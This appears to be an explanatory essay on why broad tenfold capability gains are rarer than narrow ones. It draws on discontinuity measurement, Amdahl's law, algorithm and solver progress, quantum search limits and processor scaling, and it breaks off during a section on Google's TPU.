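# Why large general improvements in capability are rarer than narrow ones, and what a general tenfold jump would imply

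## What a general improvement is and how its size is measured

Improvements in a technology can be narrow or general. A narrow improvement is a new method or machine that does one task far better than anything before it but barely changes how well related tasks are done. A general improvement makes a technology better at nearly everything people use it for. A common claim about the history of technology is that narrow gains are often enormous, a factor of ten or even a thousand, while general gains come in small steps and become large only by adding up over years. People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) argue about this claim because some of them expect AI systems to become much more capable at nearly everything in a single jump.

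A food processor is a narrow improvement. It slices a kilo of carrots in perhaps a tenth of the time it takes a cook with a knife, but it doesn't speed up the shopping or the frying, and it adds to the washing-up. Replacing a ten-year-old laptop is a more general improvement, because the new machine starts sooner and opens web pages, spreadsheets and photographs faster. The speedup varies a little from program to program, but almost all of them run faster.

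### Narrow and general gains

A narrow improvement is a gain on one task or one class of problems, while a general improvement is a gain of similar size across most of the tasks for which people use a technology. "Similar" and "most" are necessarily vague, because generality is a matter of degree and depends on which tasks are counted. The food processor is a fairly general improvement in slicing, since it works on cabbage and cheese as well as carrots. It is a narrow improvement in cooking as a whole, and it makes almost no difference to running a household.

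Measuring the size of a general improvement requires weighting the tasks it affects, usually by the time or money people spend on them, rather than just counting them. A tool might speed up nineteen of a clerk's twenty tasks and still barely shorten the day if the twentieth takes up most of it. A broad measure, such as the total output of an economy or an index built from many AI tests, combines many tasks into one number, so whoever builds it has to choose weights.

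How dramatic an invention looks can depend on the measure chosen. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton. Possible measures include the cotton it cleans per minute in a laboratory, the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cleaned cotton, the number of injuries, and the value of cotton. A large gain in cotton cleaned per minute need not show up in the value of cotton. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found more sudden advances in trends for single features than in trends for overall performance or value.

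### Jumps and accumulated gains

A gain of one order of magnitude, which means a factor of ten, can arrive in one step or in a hundred. An accumulated gain is a large total improvement made up of many smaller steps. A jump, or discontinuity, is one advance that puts a measure far above its earlier trend. The standard way of sizing a jump comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, and the unit is years. One asks how long the old trend would have needed to produce the new result, and subtracts the time that really passed:

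size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ (earlier progress per year) − years since the last value

In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. If the earlier growth was exponential, the same calculation uses the percentage growth rate. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and anything above that large.

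Now take three factories, each of which raises its output per worker from 100 units to 1,000.

- The first grows by about 26 per cent a year for ten years. Every year's figure lies where the trend would put it, so there is no jump at all, only an accumulated gain of ten times.
- The second had also been growing by 26 per cent a year, but a new machine takes it from 100 to 1,000 within a single year. Ten years of progress have arrived in one, which makes a jump of nine years. That is too small for AI Impacts to report.
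- The third had been growing by 2 per cent a year when it bought the same machine. At that rate a tenfold gain takes about 116 years, so its jump is 115 years, and large.

The factor is ten in all three cases, but they differ in how much the result would have surprised someone who had watched the earlier figures. So in a field that already moves fast, even a sudden tenfold gain may be a small jump. If a measure doubles every year, a tenfold gain is only three years and four months of ordinary progress.

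The method leaves room for judgement, mostly about what the earlier trend was. Suppose the record was 100 in 1900, 200 in 1950 and 800 in 1960. If the earlier trend was linear, the record was rising by 2 units a year and would have taken 300 years to go from 200 to 800. It took 10, so the jump is 290 years. If the trend was exponential, the record was doubling every fifty years and would have taken a century to reach 800, so the jump is 90 years. AI Impacts leans towards the exponential in doubtful cases. It also marks some jumps as robust, meaning the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departed from it.

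If progress stops for a hundred years and then all the missing progress arrives at once, the group counts the jump as zero, because it subtracts the hundred years. When a trend seems to have shifted to a faster rate, the group generally starts a new trend at the third fast point. A lasting acceleration therefore counts as a jump or two, and later progress is measured against the faster trend.

The method can't usefully measure the first instance of something. When the first Xootr scooter left the factory, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by this arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) sets such cases aside. The group argues that this doesn't exclude the most important inventions, because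 an important novelty should also move some broader measure that people were already making progress on. For instance, a machine with a wholly new ability that transformed the economy would cause a jump in how well its owners turn resources into profit. This seems right, but the argument depends on very broad measures, which the group concedes it may not have examined properly.

### When "ten times better" has a meaning

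"Ten times" is meaningful only for some quantities. The usual guide to which ones is Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, which sorts scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. On an interval scale, such as calendar dates or temperature in Centigrade, equal gaps stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. A day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day at 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. On a ratio scale, such as length, weight, counts or periods of time, zero means none of the quantity, and "twice" means the same thing in any unit. Stevens's test is that if you can add a constant to every value and the scale still works, it is not a ratio scale.

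A tenfold change in speed, cost or the length of a task is tenfold in any unit. A machine that finishes in one minute what used to take ten is ten times faster, whether time is measured in minutes or seconds.

A percentage score on an exam is a trickier case. The number of right answers is on a ratio scale, so 60 right answers are twice as many as 30. But people almost always care about the ability behind the score, and a pupil with twice the marks need not be twice as good at mathematics. Scores also stop at 100 per cent, so nobody who starts at 30 per cent can improve tenfold. If an AI system goes from 90 per cent to 99, its score rises by a tenth while its errors fall by a factor of ten, and the percentages alone don't determine which of these is the size of the improvement.

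Ratings are a worse measure of size. In the Elo system, which chess players use, the predicted result of a game depends only on the gap between the two players' ratings, so adding a thousand points to every rating would change no predictions. A rating of 3,000 is therefore not double a rating of 1,500 in any useful sense. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of winning of about ten to one, but it would be strange to call the stronger player ten times better at chess.

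The same is true of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an often-quoted score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests of AI models. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Because those values are arbitrary, it is meaningless to call GPT-5 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this rests on an assumption about how test scores relate to ability. One can sometimes convert ECI points into a quantity with a real zero. When the index came out, a 5-point rise went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon estimated by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On that conversion,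 a tenfold increase in task length would be about 17 points, though it may not be a tenfold increase in usefulness.

Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress avoids part of this difficulty, because it doesn't require deciding how many times better the new system is. If the earlier trend was steady, the method requires only that equal gaps on the scale represent equal amounts of improvement, so it works on ratings. AI Impacts gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings rose abruptly in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of earlier progress.

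### Amdahl's law

When a tool speeds up one part of a job, the time taken by the rest limits how much faster the whole job can get. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this argument in reply to others in his field who wanted to gain speed by joining many processors together (Amdahl 1967). He wrote that about 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary production runs went on managing data, a share that had hardly changed in ten years. This work seemed to have to run in sequence, so extra processors could not divide it up. A machine built for one purpose might halve it but would very probably not cut it to a third. From these figures he derived a ceiling of five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. A job that keeps 20 per cent of its old running time can become at most five times faster, and one that keeps 14 per cent about seven times, however quickly the rest goes.

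His paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the old working time that the tool affects, s is the factor by which it speeds up that share, and S is the speedup of the whole. If the old job took one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − p and the improved part now takes p/s. Their sum is the new time, and one divided by the new time is the speedup.

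Three cases show how strictly the rule limits the overall speedup. If chopping takes 10 per cent of the time needed to make dinner, and a magic knife cuts that time to zero, then S = 1/0.9, and dinner is ready 1.11 times as fast. If a tool makes 90 per cent of a job ten times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 5.3. In a ten-hour job, nine hours shrink to 54 minutes, and the unchanged hour becomes more than half of the new total. A second tenfold improvement to the same part would speed up the whole job by only another 1.7 times.

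The third case starts from a tenfold overall gain and works out how much of the work a tool must affect to achieve it. The new time must be a tenth of the old, so the part the tool doesn't affect can take up at most a tenth of the old time. Even an infinitely fast tool must therefore affect at least 90 per cent of the work. A tool that is a hundred times faster must affect about 91 per cent of it, one that is twenty times faster about 95 per cent, and one that is ten times faster all of it.

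At least when the gain is measured in time, the share p of the work that is sped up measures how general the gain is. When p is small, s hardly matters, so speeding up a tenth of the work a thousandfold saves about as much time as speeding it up tenfold. The overall speedup approaches s only as p approaches one.

The formula holds for a fixed mix of work, but people often do more of a task when it becomes faster. Gustafson (1988) made this objection in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, based on his team's experience with a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. In three of their programs, which simulated stress in beams, surface waves and the flow of fluids, between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the work had to run in sequence. Amdahl's formula would limit the speedup to about 110 to 200 times, but the team reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 times.

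They did this by enlarging the problems. Scientists with a faster computer usually choose a finer grid or more time steps and let the run take as long as before. The parallel part of the work grows with the problem, while the sequential part stays about the same. Gustafson therefore holds the running time constant and calculates how long the enlarged job would have taken on one processor. A job that takes one unit of time on N processors would have taken s′ + p′N units on one, where s′ and p′ are the shares of the N-processor running time spent on the sequential and parallel parts.

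If the user of the tool that is ten times faster still spends 90 per cent of the day on the part it helps, the day's work would have taken 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 days at the old speeds. That is a speedup of 9.1, compared with 5.3 for the fixed job. The two results are consistent because they describe different jobs. At the old speeds, the part that the tool improves would have taken almost 99 per cent of the time for the enlarged job, and with p at that level Amdahl's formula also gives 9.1.

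How much this makes up for a gain being narrow depends on what people want more of. The figure of 9.1 includes the extra work at the time it would once have taken, although nobody used to think it worth that time. It also represents ten times as much of one thing and no more of the other. A physicist may well want the finer grid, but a cook with a food processor has little use for ten times as many carrots. The cook's saved time goes to the shopping and the frying, which take as long as before.

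## Algorithms: large speedups for single problems

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a well-defined problem, such as sorting a list of names or finding the shortest route between two towns. Progress in algorithms is unusually easy to measure, because one can count the steps the old and new methods take. It is also narrow almost by definition, since a better way to sort names doesn't help find routes.

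For a long time the evidence came from a few famous successes. In 2010 a council of scientists told the US President that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. They relied on the mathematician Martin Grötschel's example of a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute by 2003. Processors had become about 1,000 times faster and algorithms about 43,000 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 43 million. In *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an early draft of their work on the subject, Sherry and Thompson objected that this was one case and might not be typical.

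### A survey of 113 problems

To find out what is typical, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks from 11 fields of computer science to list the problems that the textbook authors thought important. They then traced each problem's history through more than 1,137 research papers. Algorithms that solve the same problem form a family, so merge sort and bubble sort both belong to the family for sorting by comparison. The survey covers 113 families, with about eight algorithms in each.

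Sherry and Thompson counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the rate at which the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the input. Computer scientists write O(n²) for a method whose steps grow no faster than some constant times n², where n is the size of the input. Doubling the input roughly quadruples the steps. The notation ignores the constant, so a method that halves the steps at every size didn't count as an improvement. To measure an improvement, they divided the old number of steps by the new one at a chosen n. They then converted each family's total gain into an average yearly rate.

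Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. At the other extreme, 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, which means at least elevenfold every year on average. These were families whose first algorithm took exponential time, so that each extra item multiplied the work, until someone found a method in polynomial time, such as n² or n³. How the rest compared with hardware depended on the size of the problem:

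| Problem size | Yearly improvement of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The percentages rise because an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly saves more time on larger inputs. The improvement therefore depends on input size, even for a single problem. In nearest-neighbour search, the task of finding the stored point closest to a given one, better algorithms made this 15 times faster with a hundred points and about 4 million times faster with a hundred million.

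Ignoring constants could have inflated these figures if algorithms with slower-growing step counts tended to have larger constants. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing fuller step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65 per cent of the families, and the gains were nearly the same. They name an exception in matrix multiplication. The algorithms with the fastest-growing savings, which go back to a 1990 method by Coppersmith and Winograd, have such huge constants that Sherry and Thompson know of nobody who has implemented them.

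The gains also came unevenly. Processor speeds rose smoothly, whereas algorithm families had an average of only 1.44 improvements each after their first algorithm, and some of those improvements were enormous.

### A million-fold gain on one problem

The maximum subarray problem is to find the run of neighbouring entries with the largest sum in a list of numbers, some of them negative. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, −7, 2, the best run is 4, −1, 6, which adds up to 9. The problem arises in genetics and other fields.

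Ulf Grenander proposed the problem in 1977 with a brute-force solution that adds up the entries between every possible starting point and every possible end point. This takes on the order of n³ steps. Most of the additions repeat earlier ones, because the sum of eleven consecutive entries is the sum of the first ten plus the eleventh. Keeping a running total for each starting point avoids this repetition and reduces the work to the order of n² steps. For a list of a million numbers, this change alone makes the computation about a million times faster.

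Michael Shamos then cut the work to n log n by splitting the list in half, solving each half and checking the runs that cross the middle. In 1982 Kadane found a method that reads the list only once. At each entry it keeps the best sum of any run ending there, and it drops the earlier part of the run as soon as that part's sum turns negative. For the list above, these sums are 3, −2, 4, 3, 9, 2 and 4, and the largest, 9, is the answer.

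| Growth of the work | Steps for a million numbers | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |
| n² | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| n log n | 20 million | 0.02 seconds |
| n | 1 million | 0.001 seconds |

The last method improves on the first by a factor of 10¹² and came about five years later. By one measure in Sherry and Thompson's draft, computer hardware has improved by a factor of about 50,000 since 1978. No method can have a lower growth rate than the last one, since any method has to read all n numbers.

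### How far the gains spread

Suppose that half of a computing centre's time goes to problems whose algorithms haven't improved, and that the other half of its work becomes s times faster. Amdahl's formula then gives

S = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/s)

The whole workload speeds up 1.8 times if s is ten and 1.999998 times if s is a million, and the speedup stays below two however large s is.

This calculation illustrates the effect of an unimproved half. It isn't an estimate for real computers, because half of the families in a survey of textbooks need not account for half of anyone's running time. The largest gains are also hard to weigh, because the problems they apply to took up almost none of the old workload. Nobody ran an exponential method on a million items, since it would never have finished. These gains mainly made new kinds of work possible.

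Sherry and Thompson left out most special cases, such as multiplying matrices that are mostly zeros, because a faster method for a special case doesn't speed up the full problem. They kept those that textbooks treat as separate problems. Counting every special case would add many more large gains, each narrower than the ones in the survey.

One reason so many families did not improve is that their algorithms were already as good as they could be. Liu (2021) collected proofs about the least work needed to solve each of the 113 problems in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*. Sorting by comparison is the textbook example. Ten items can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders. In the worst case, each comparison of two items rules out at most half of the remaining orders, so any method needs at least 22 comparisons to sort ten items. For n items, the minimum grows as n log n, and merge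 sort already achieves that rate.

By Liu's count, 64 per cent of the families had reached their optimal growth rate and a further 15 per cent were close to it. Only four families still had room for an exponential improvement. This count is generous because it treats NP-hard problems as optimal, including the travelling-salesman problem of finding the shortest tour of a set of towns. A polynomial method for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, and 15 per cent of Liu's lower bounds rest on conjectures of this kind. Later papers from the same group at MIT differ on the share of families that are optimal. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) repeats the 64 per cent, while *The Impact of Approximation on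 Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) gives around half.

People can sometimes get round such limits by accepting an approximate answer. Finding the shortest tour for one travelling-salesman problem with 85,900 stops took 136 processor-years. An approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. But Li and colleagues found that approximation had brought significant gains on only about a fifth of 118 problems, and that the gains were nearly always either negligible or enormous. Some problems can't be approximated, since a yes-or-no question has no nearly right answer. For others, few researchers have tried, so the fraction may grow.

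Deep learning also produces approximate answers. Li and colleagues argue that if few textbook problems have approximations with guaranteed accuracy, many of the functions that neural networks learn will probably lack guarantees too. That seems plausible, but a system can work well on the cases people meet in practice without a worst-case guarantee.

Memory use shows much the same pattern as speed. Rome and colleagues found that in nearly 80 per cent of the families, no later algorithm's memory use grew more slowly with problem size than the first algorithm's.

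### Solvers: a more general tool

Programs called solvers are a good place to look for large general gains from algorithms, because very different customers can use the same solver. Some solvers do linear programming, which finds the best value of a total, such as cost or profit, subject to limits, when the total and the limits are all sums of the variables multiplied by fixed numbers. Mixed-integer programming also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline buys. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, mentions early uses in moving factories, planning investment in refineries and choosing which British coal mines to close.

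Bixby, who helped found two of the main solver companies, estimates that between 1988 and 2004 better algorithms made linear programming about 3,300 times faster on average, and better machines made it another 1,600 times faster. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speedup for mixed-integer problems between 1991 and 2015, with hardware held fixed.

An average is the right figure here because single cases can mislead. Slides from the solver company Gurobi (2017) describe a planning model with 1.6 million variables that became 43,500 times faster to solve by 2003. This seems to be the model in Grötschel's example, and its speedup is about 13 times Bixby's average.

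Most of the total speedup came in small steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) includes a chart of solver speed on 1,892 mixed-integer problems, in which speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. The line is smooth partly because it averages so many problems that a large speedup on a few of them barely changes the average.

*The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that the version of a leading solver that introduced cutting planes, along with various supporting features, was almost ten times faster than the version before. Sudden, large gains in fairly general tools therefore do happen. This jump is still small by AI Impacts' measure, because at a doubling every 13 months, a tenfold gain equals about three and a half years of ordinary progress, minus the time since the previous version. Bixby labelled the step "Mining Theoretical Backlog", and he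 reports in his history that mixed-integer codes had stayed largely unchanged until the late 1990s. Part of the gain therefore came from using existing ideas that nobody had yet built into commercial software.

A cutting plane is an extra limit that removes fractional answers without removing any whole-number ones. Suppose a firm buys x large trucks and y small ones, and its budget imposes the limit 2x + 2y ≤ 7. Dividing by two gives x + y ≤ 3.5. But x + y has to be a whole number, so the solver can tighten this to x + y ≤ 3, which removes the fractional answers where x + y is between 3 and 3.5. Without cuts, the solver would have to remove them by branching, or splitting the problem into cases such as "x is at most 1" and "x is at least 2" and solving each separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially.

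Another important technique is presolve, which removes limits that can't affect the answer and variables whose values are already settled, before the main search begins. Bixby (2002) wrote that cutting planes and presolve designed for integer problems were often enough by themselves to make unsolvable models straightforward. Other gains came from better rules for choosing where to branch and from arithmetic designed for sparse models, in which each limit involves only a few variables.

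Nearly all of these methods exploit structure that only some models have. Mixed-integer programming is NP-hard, and on a model without useful structure the solver still faces an exponential search. The exact share of the total speedup that these methods supplied is hard to determine because they work on each other's output. For example, cuts work better on a model that presolve has simplified.

A modern solver is in effect a large collection of narrow methods. Each method helps some models a great deal, so a customer who runs many different models sees a broad improvement. This agrees with *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), which reports speedups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s, from hardware and algorithms combined, and attributes them to decades of small improvements rather than any single technique.

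More recent gains from algorithms alone look slower. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) gives a speedup of about nine times for linear programming and about 50 times for mixed-integer programming, which is a doubling roughly every three and a half years. Hardware became about 20 times faster over the same period. The averages for algorithms have a very high variance, and they leave out much of the progress, because the old codes couldn't solve many of today's problems in any reasonable time. According to Gurobi's slides, linear programming had made little progress since 2004. Work on solvers for graphics chips has since revived progress somewhat. *cuPDLPx* (2025) reports one that is about three to seven times faster than its predecessor, depending on the settings.

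### Factoring and the share of big jumps

Factoring, which means finding the primes that multiply to give a number, is the usual example of a large speedup on a single problem. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher, whose security depends on factoring being hard, published a 129-digit number and challenged readers to factor it. The popular estimate was quadrillions of years, even on a machine that could do a billion modular multiplications a second. Researchers and volunteers factored it in 1994, after about eight months of computing.

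The obvious method is to try every possible divisor, and for a 129-digit number there can be around 10⁶⁴ of them. The 1994 team used the quadratic sieve, which looks for different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target. Take 1,649 as the target:

- 41² leaves a remainder of 32, and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80².
- So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. Since 41 × 43 itself leaves 114, the difference 114 − 80 = 34 may share a factor with the target.
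- It does, because both are divisible by 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

The work still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits, but far more slowly than it does for trying every divisor.

The estimate of quadrillions of years makes the progress after 1977 look larger than it was. The 1978 paper that introduced the RSA cipher contains a formula for the running time of a good factoring method, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁷ steps for a 129-digit number, or 23 years at a billion steps a second. By then, methods on paper had already cut the work from 10⁶⁴ steps to fewer than 10¹⁸, and much of the later progress came from better implementation and more computers. The gain was still enormous, but it didn't speed up unrelated tasks such as sorting names or scheduling trucks.

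Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, guessed in an online discussion that about 10 per cent of algorithmic progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps and the rest from fairly smooth improvement. He was measuring progress in orders of magnitude, so if an algorithm became ten billion times faster, jumps would account for a factor of ten and smooth improvement for the remaining factor of a billion. He expected the jumps' share to be smaller on a stricter view of which problems people care about, and said that his knowledge of the field wasn't deep.

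The other person in the discussion was thinking of the difference between slow sorting methods, such as bubble sort, and fast ones, such as merge sort. But he largely agreed that performance is smoother than ideas are, because turning an idea into performance takes money, work and further ideas. He still made an exception for the early stage of work on a problem, when people find a reasonably good algorithm quite quickly.

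Christiano's guess is about the right size for mixed-integer solvers. Their total gain of 780,000 times is nearly six orders of magnitude, and the release that added cutting planes supplied almost one of them, or about a sixth. His guess is harder to reconcile with the large, infrequent improvements that Sherry and Thompson found, but much of the conflict comes from different starting points. Sherry and Thompson measure each family from its first algorithm, often a brute-force method that nobody would have run on a million items, so their totals include the early stage that Christiano excluded. They also count operations in the worst case, while Christiano was thinking of performance at the sizes people actually run. His picture of mostly gradual progress looks more plausible for problems that already have a decent method, though it remains a guess.

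### Quantum computers: a limit with a proof

In most of these cases, we can only observe that large gains were narrow, but for quantum computers there is a proof that a certain kind of general gain is impossible. Sherry and Thompson left quantum algorithms out of their survey because suitable machines weren't yet available. The results below also concern the number of steps, regardless of hardware speed.

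Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor a number in polynomial time, with the work growing roughly as the cube of the number of digits. No known method for ordinary computers runs in polynomial time. Shor's algorithm finds a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the remainders left when powers of 7 are divided by 15. These are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four again, so the period is four. Since 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 15 divides 7⁴ − 1, which is (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. The number 15 shares the factor 3 with 48 and the factor 5 with 50.

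For a number with hundreds of digits, the period can be far too long for an ordinary computer to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can work with a combination of a vast number of powers at once, but reading out the result would normally reveal only one. Because the remainders repeat, the computer can make the combination interfere with itself, as waves do, so that wrong answers tend to cancel and it can recover the period.

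Search has no such pattern to exploit. For example, a lock might have 40 on-off switches and open for only one of their roughly 1.1 trillion combinations. If testing a combination reveals only whether it opens the lock, an ordinary computer has to test half of them on average, or about 550 billion. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that needs about 0.79 times the square root of the number of combinations, or about 820,000 tests for this lock.

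That saves a factor of nearly 700,000 in tests, but it may save much less time. If each quantum test took a million times longer than an ordinary one, the quantum computer would be slower. The number of tests also still grows exponentially with the number of switches. With 80 switches, Grover's method needs about 860 billion tests, slightly more than an ordinary computer needs for 40. Grover's method therefore only roughly doubles the number of switches a computer can handle with the same number of tests, while Shor's algorithm avoids exponential growth.

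Nobody will find a much better method for the lock, because Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in a 1997 paper that every quantum method needs at least on the order of √N tests for N settings. In their proof, a quantum state gives each setting an amplitude, and the squares of the amplitudes add up to at most one, so the average amplitude is at most 1/√N. A test can reveal the right setting only through the amplitude on that setting, so for a typical setting each test changes the state by no more than about 2/√N. It takes on the order of √N tests for these changes to add up to a detectable difference.

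This matters beyond locks because search works on any problem where one can list the candidates and check each one, including the travelling-salesman problem and the planning models that solvers handle. An exponentially faster quantum search would greatly speed up all of these at once. The proof rules out getting that speedup by testing candidates alone. It leaves open whether a quantum method could exploit the structure of a particular problem, as Shor's algorithm does.

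In 1998 Robert Beals and colleagues proved a limit on quantum speedups for yes-or-no problems in which the input can be any string of bits. If a quantum computer needs T lookups of input bits to solve such a problem, an ordinary computer needs at most some constant times T⁶, so the quantum saving is at most polynomial. For some of these problems, such as deciding whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even, a quantum computer only halves the number of lookups. An exponential saving in lookups requires some guarantee about the input, such as the guarantee in period-finding that the sequence repeats.

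## Computer chips: steady general gains and specialised leaps

General-purpose processors, the main chips in ordinary computers, are probably the strongest example of an enormous improvement that was also general. Estimates of how much faster they have become since the first single-chip microprocessor of 1971 range from about 400,000 times to more than four million. The economist Robin Hanson estimated on Overcoming Bias that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper over four decades, and doubted that any other widely useful thing had improved nearly as fast. A million-fold gain in forty years averages 41 per cent a year, which amounts to six successive tenfold gains of nearly seven years each.

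### Why smaller transistors made almost every program faster

A processor is made of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would grow exponentially. The number then doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Neuromorphic engineering* puts the total growth at almost 90 million times, from 2,300 transistors on an early microprocessor to 200 billion on a modern graphics chip.

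Much of the gain in program speed came from making transistors smaller, since adding more of them doesn't by itself make a program run faster. A smaller transistor needs less electric charge to switch on or off, so it switches faster and gives off less heat. A processor carries out a small step at each tick of a clock. If the transistors switch twice as fast, the clock can tick twice as often, and a program finishes in about half the time unless it has to wait for memory. Nobody has to rewrite the program, and it doesn't matter whether the program plays chess or prints invoices. The slides in Thompson (2020) show clocks going from 25 million ticks a second in 1985 to 3 billion in 2002, a factor of 120.

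Designers also got more performance out of each generation of transistors. According to *An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth* (2004), processor performance grew by 41 per cent a year between 1996 and 2004, while clock speeds grew by 29 per cent. Faster transistors contributed about 20 per cent a year to clock speeds, and the rest of the clock gain came from longer pipelines, which divide each instruction into more and shorter stages. The remaining performance growth, about 9 per cent a year (1.41 ÷ 1.29), came from doing more work per clock cycle.

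### Why the gain slowed

The trouble was heat. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose engineers make a transistor 1.4 times shorter and narrower, so that twice as many fit in the same area. C falls by a factor of 1.4. If V falls by the same factor, f can rise by 1.4 and each transistor still uses only half as much power. The new chip has twice as many transistors, all of them faster, and gives off no more heat than the old one.

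This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s, when engineers could barely lower the voltage further without the transistors leaking too much current. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink and the same faster clock leave the power per transistor unchanged, and the chip gives off twice the heat. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) names power as the main reason that clock speeds stalled. A 2018 processor in Thompson's slides runs at 4 billion ticks a second. If clock speeds had kept growing as they did from 1985 to 2002, it would have run at about 270 billion.

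Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. The 2018 chip has six. But a program written as a single sequence of steps runs on one core and gains nothing directly from the other five. A programmer can split the program across cores, but Amdahl's law limits the gain. The benefit of a new chip therefore came to depend far more on the program.

### The SPECint record

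The usual record of general-purpose speed is SPECint, a set of test programs that includes a compiler and a file compressor. As *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) explains, its purpose is to measure how fast a processor does whole-number work in a single sequence. Thompson's slides give the yearly growth rates, from which one can calculate how long a tenfold gain takes:

| Period | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
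|---|---|---|
| 1994–2003 | 52% | 5.5 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 11 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 20 years |
| 2015–2018 | 4% | 59 years |

Together, these rates amount to a roughly 400-fold gain in speed over 24 years. Even in the best period, speed grew by a factor of only about 1.5 per year.

The last row covers just three years, and other readings of the benchmark show a milder slowdown. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) looks at average desktop computers and links versions of SPECint using machines tested on two of them. It finds growth of 26 per cent a year on the 1992 version and 10.5 per cent on the 2017 version, so a tenfold gain would take about 10 years at the early rate and 23 at the late one. By its count, the average desktop of 2025 was over 100 times faster than that of 1992. The sources disagree about how fast early growth was and how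 far it fell, but none shows a tenfold gain arriving in a single step.

### Google's Tensor Processing Unit

The designers of a specialised chip can leave out whatever its one kind of work doesn't need. In 2013 Google projected that it would have to double its data centres to run its speech-recognition networks if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It set out to build a chip with ten times the cost-performance of graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed for drawing images and do many simple calculations at once. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months.

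Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adding up the products. The main part of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a grid of 256 by 256 small units, each of which does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. At 700 million ticks a second, the grid performs 92 trillion operations a second, although its clock is less than a third as fast as that of the server processor in Google's comparison. The weights stay in the grid while the inputs flow through it, so the chip reads from its larger memory much less often. This saves power because those reads use far more of it than the arithmetic does.

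The grid is designed for 8-bit whole numbers, which have only 256 possible values. That is usually precise enough for running a trained network, and an 8-bit multiplication can use a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. Control circuits occupy 2 per cent of the TPU and are much larger on an ordinary processor.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel processor on six networks that represented 95 per cent of Google's demand for running neural networks:

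| Type of network | Share of TPU use | Speedup over the Intel processor |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptrons (the plainest layered networks) | 61% | 41 and 18.5 times |
| LSTMs (networks for sequences such as speech and text) | 29% | 3.5 and 1.2 times |
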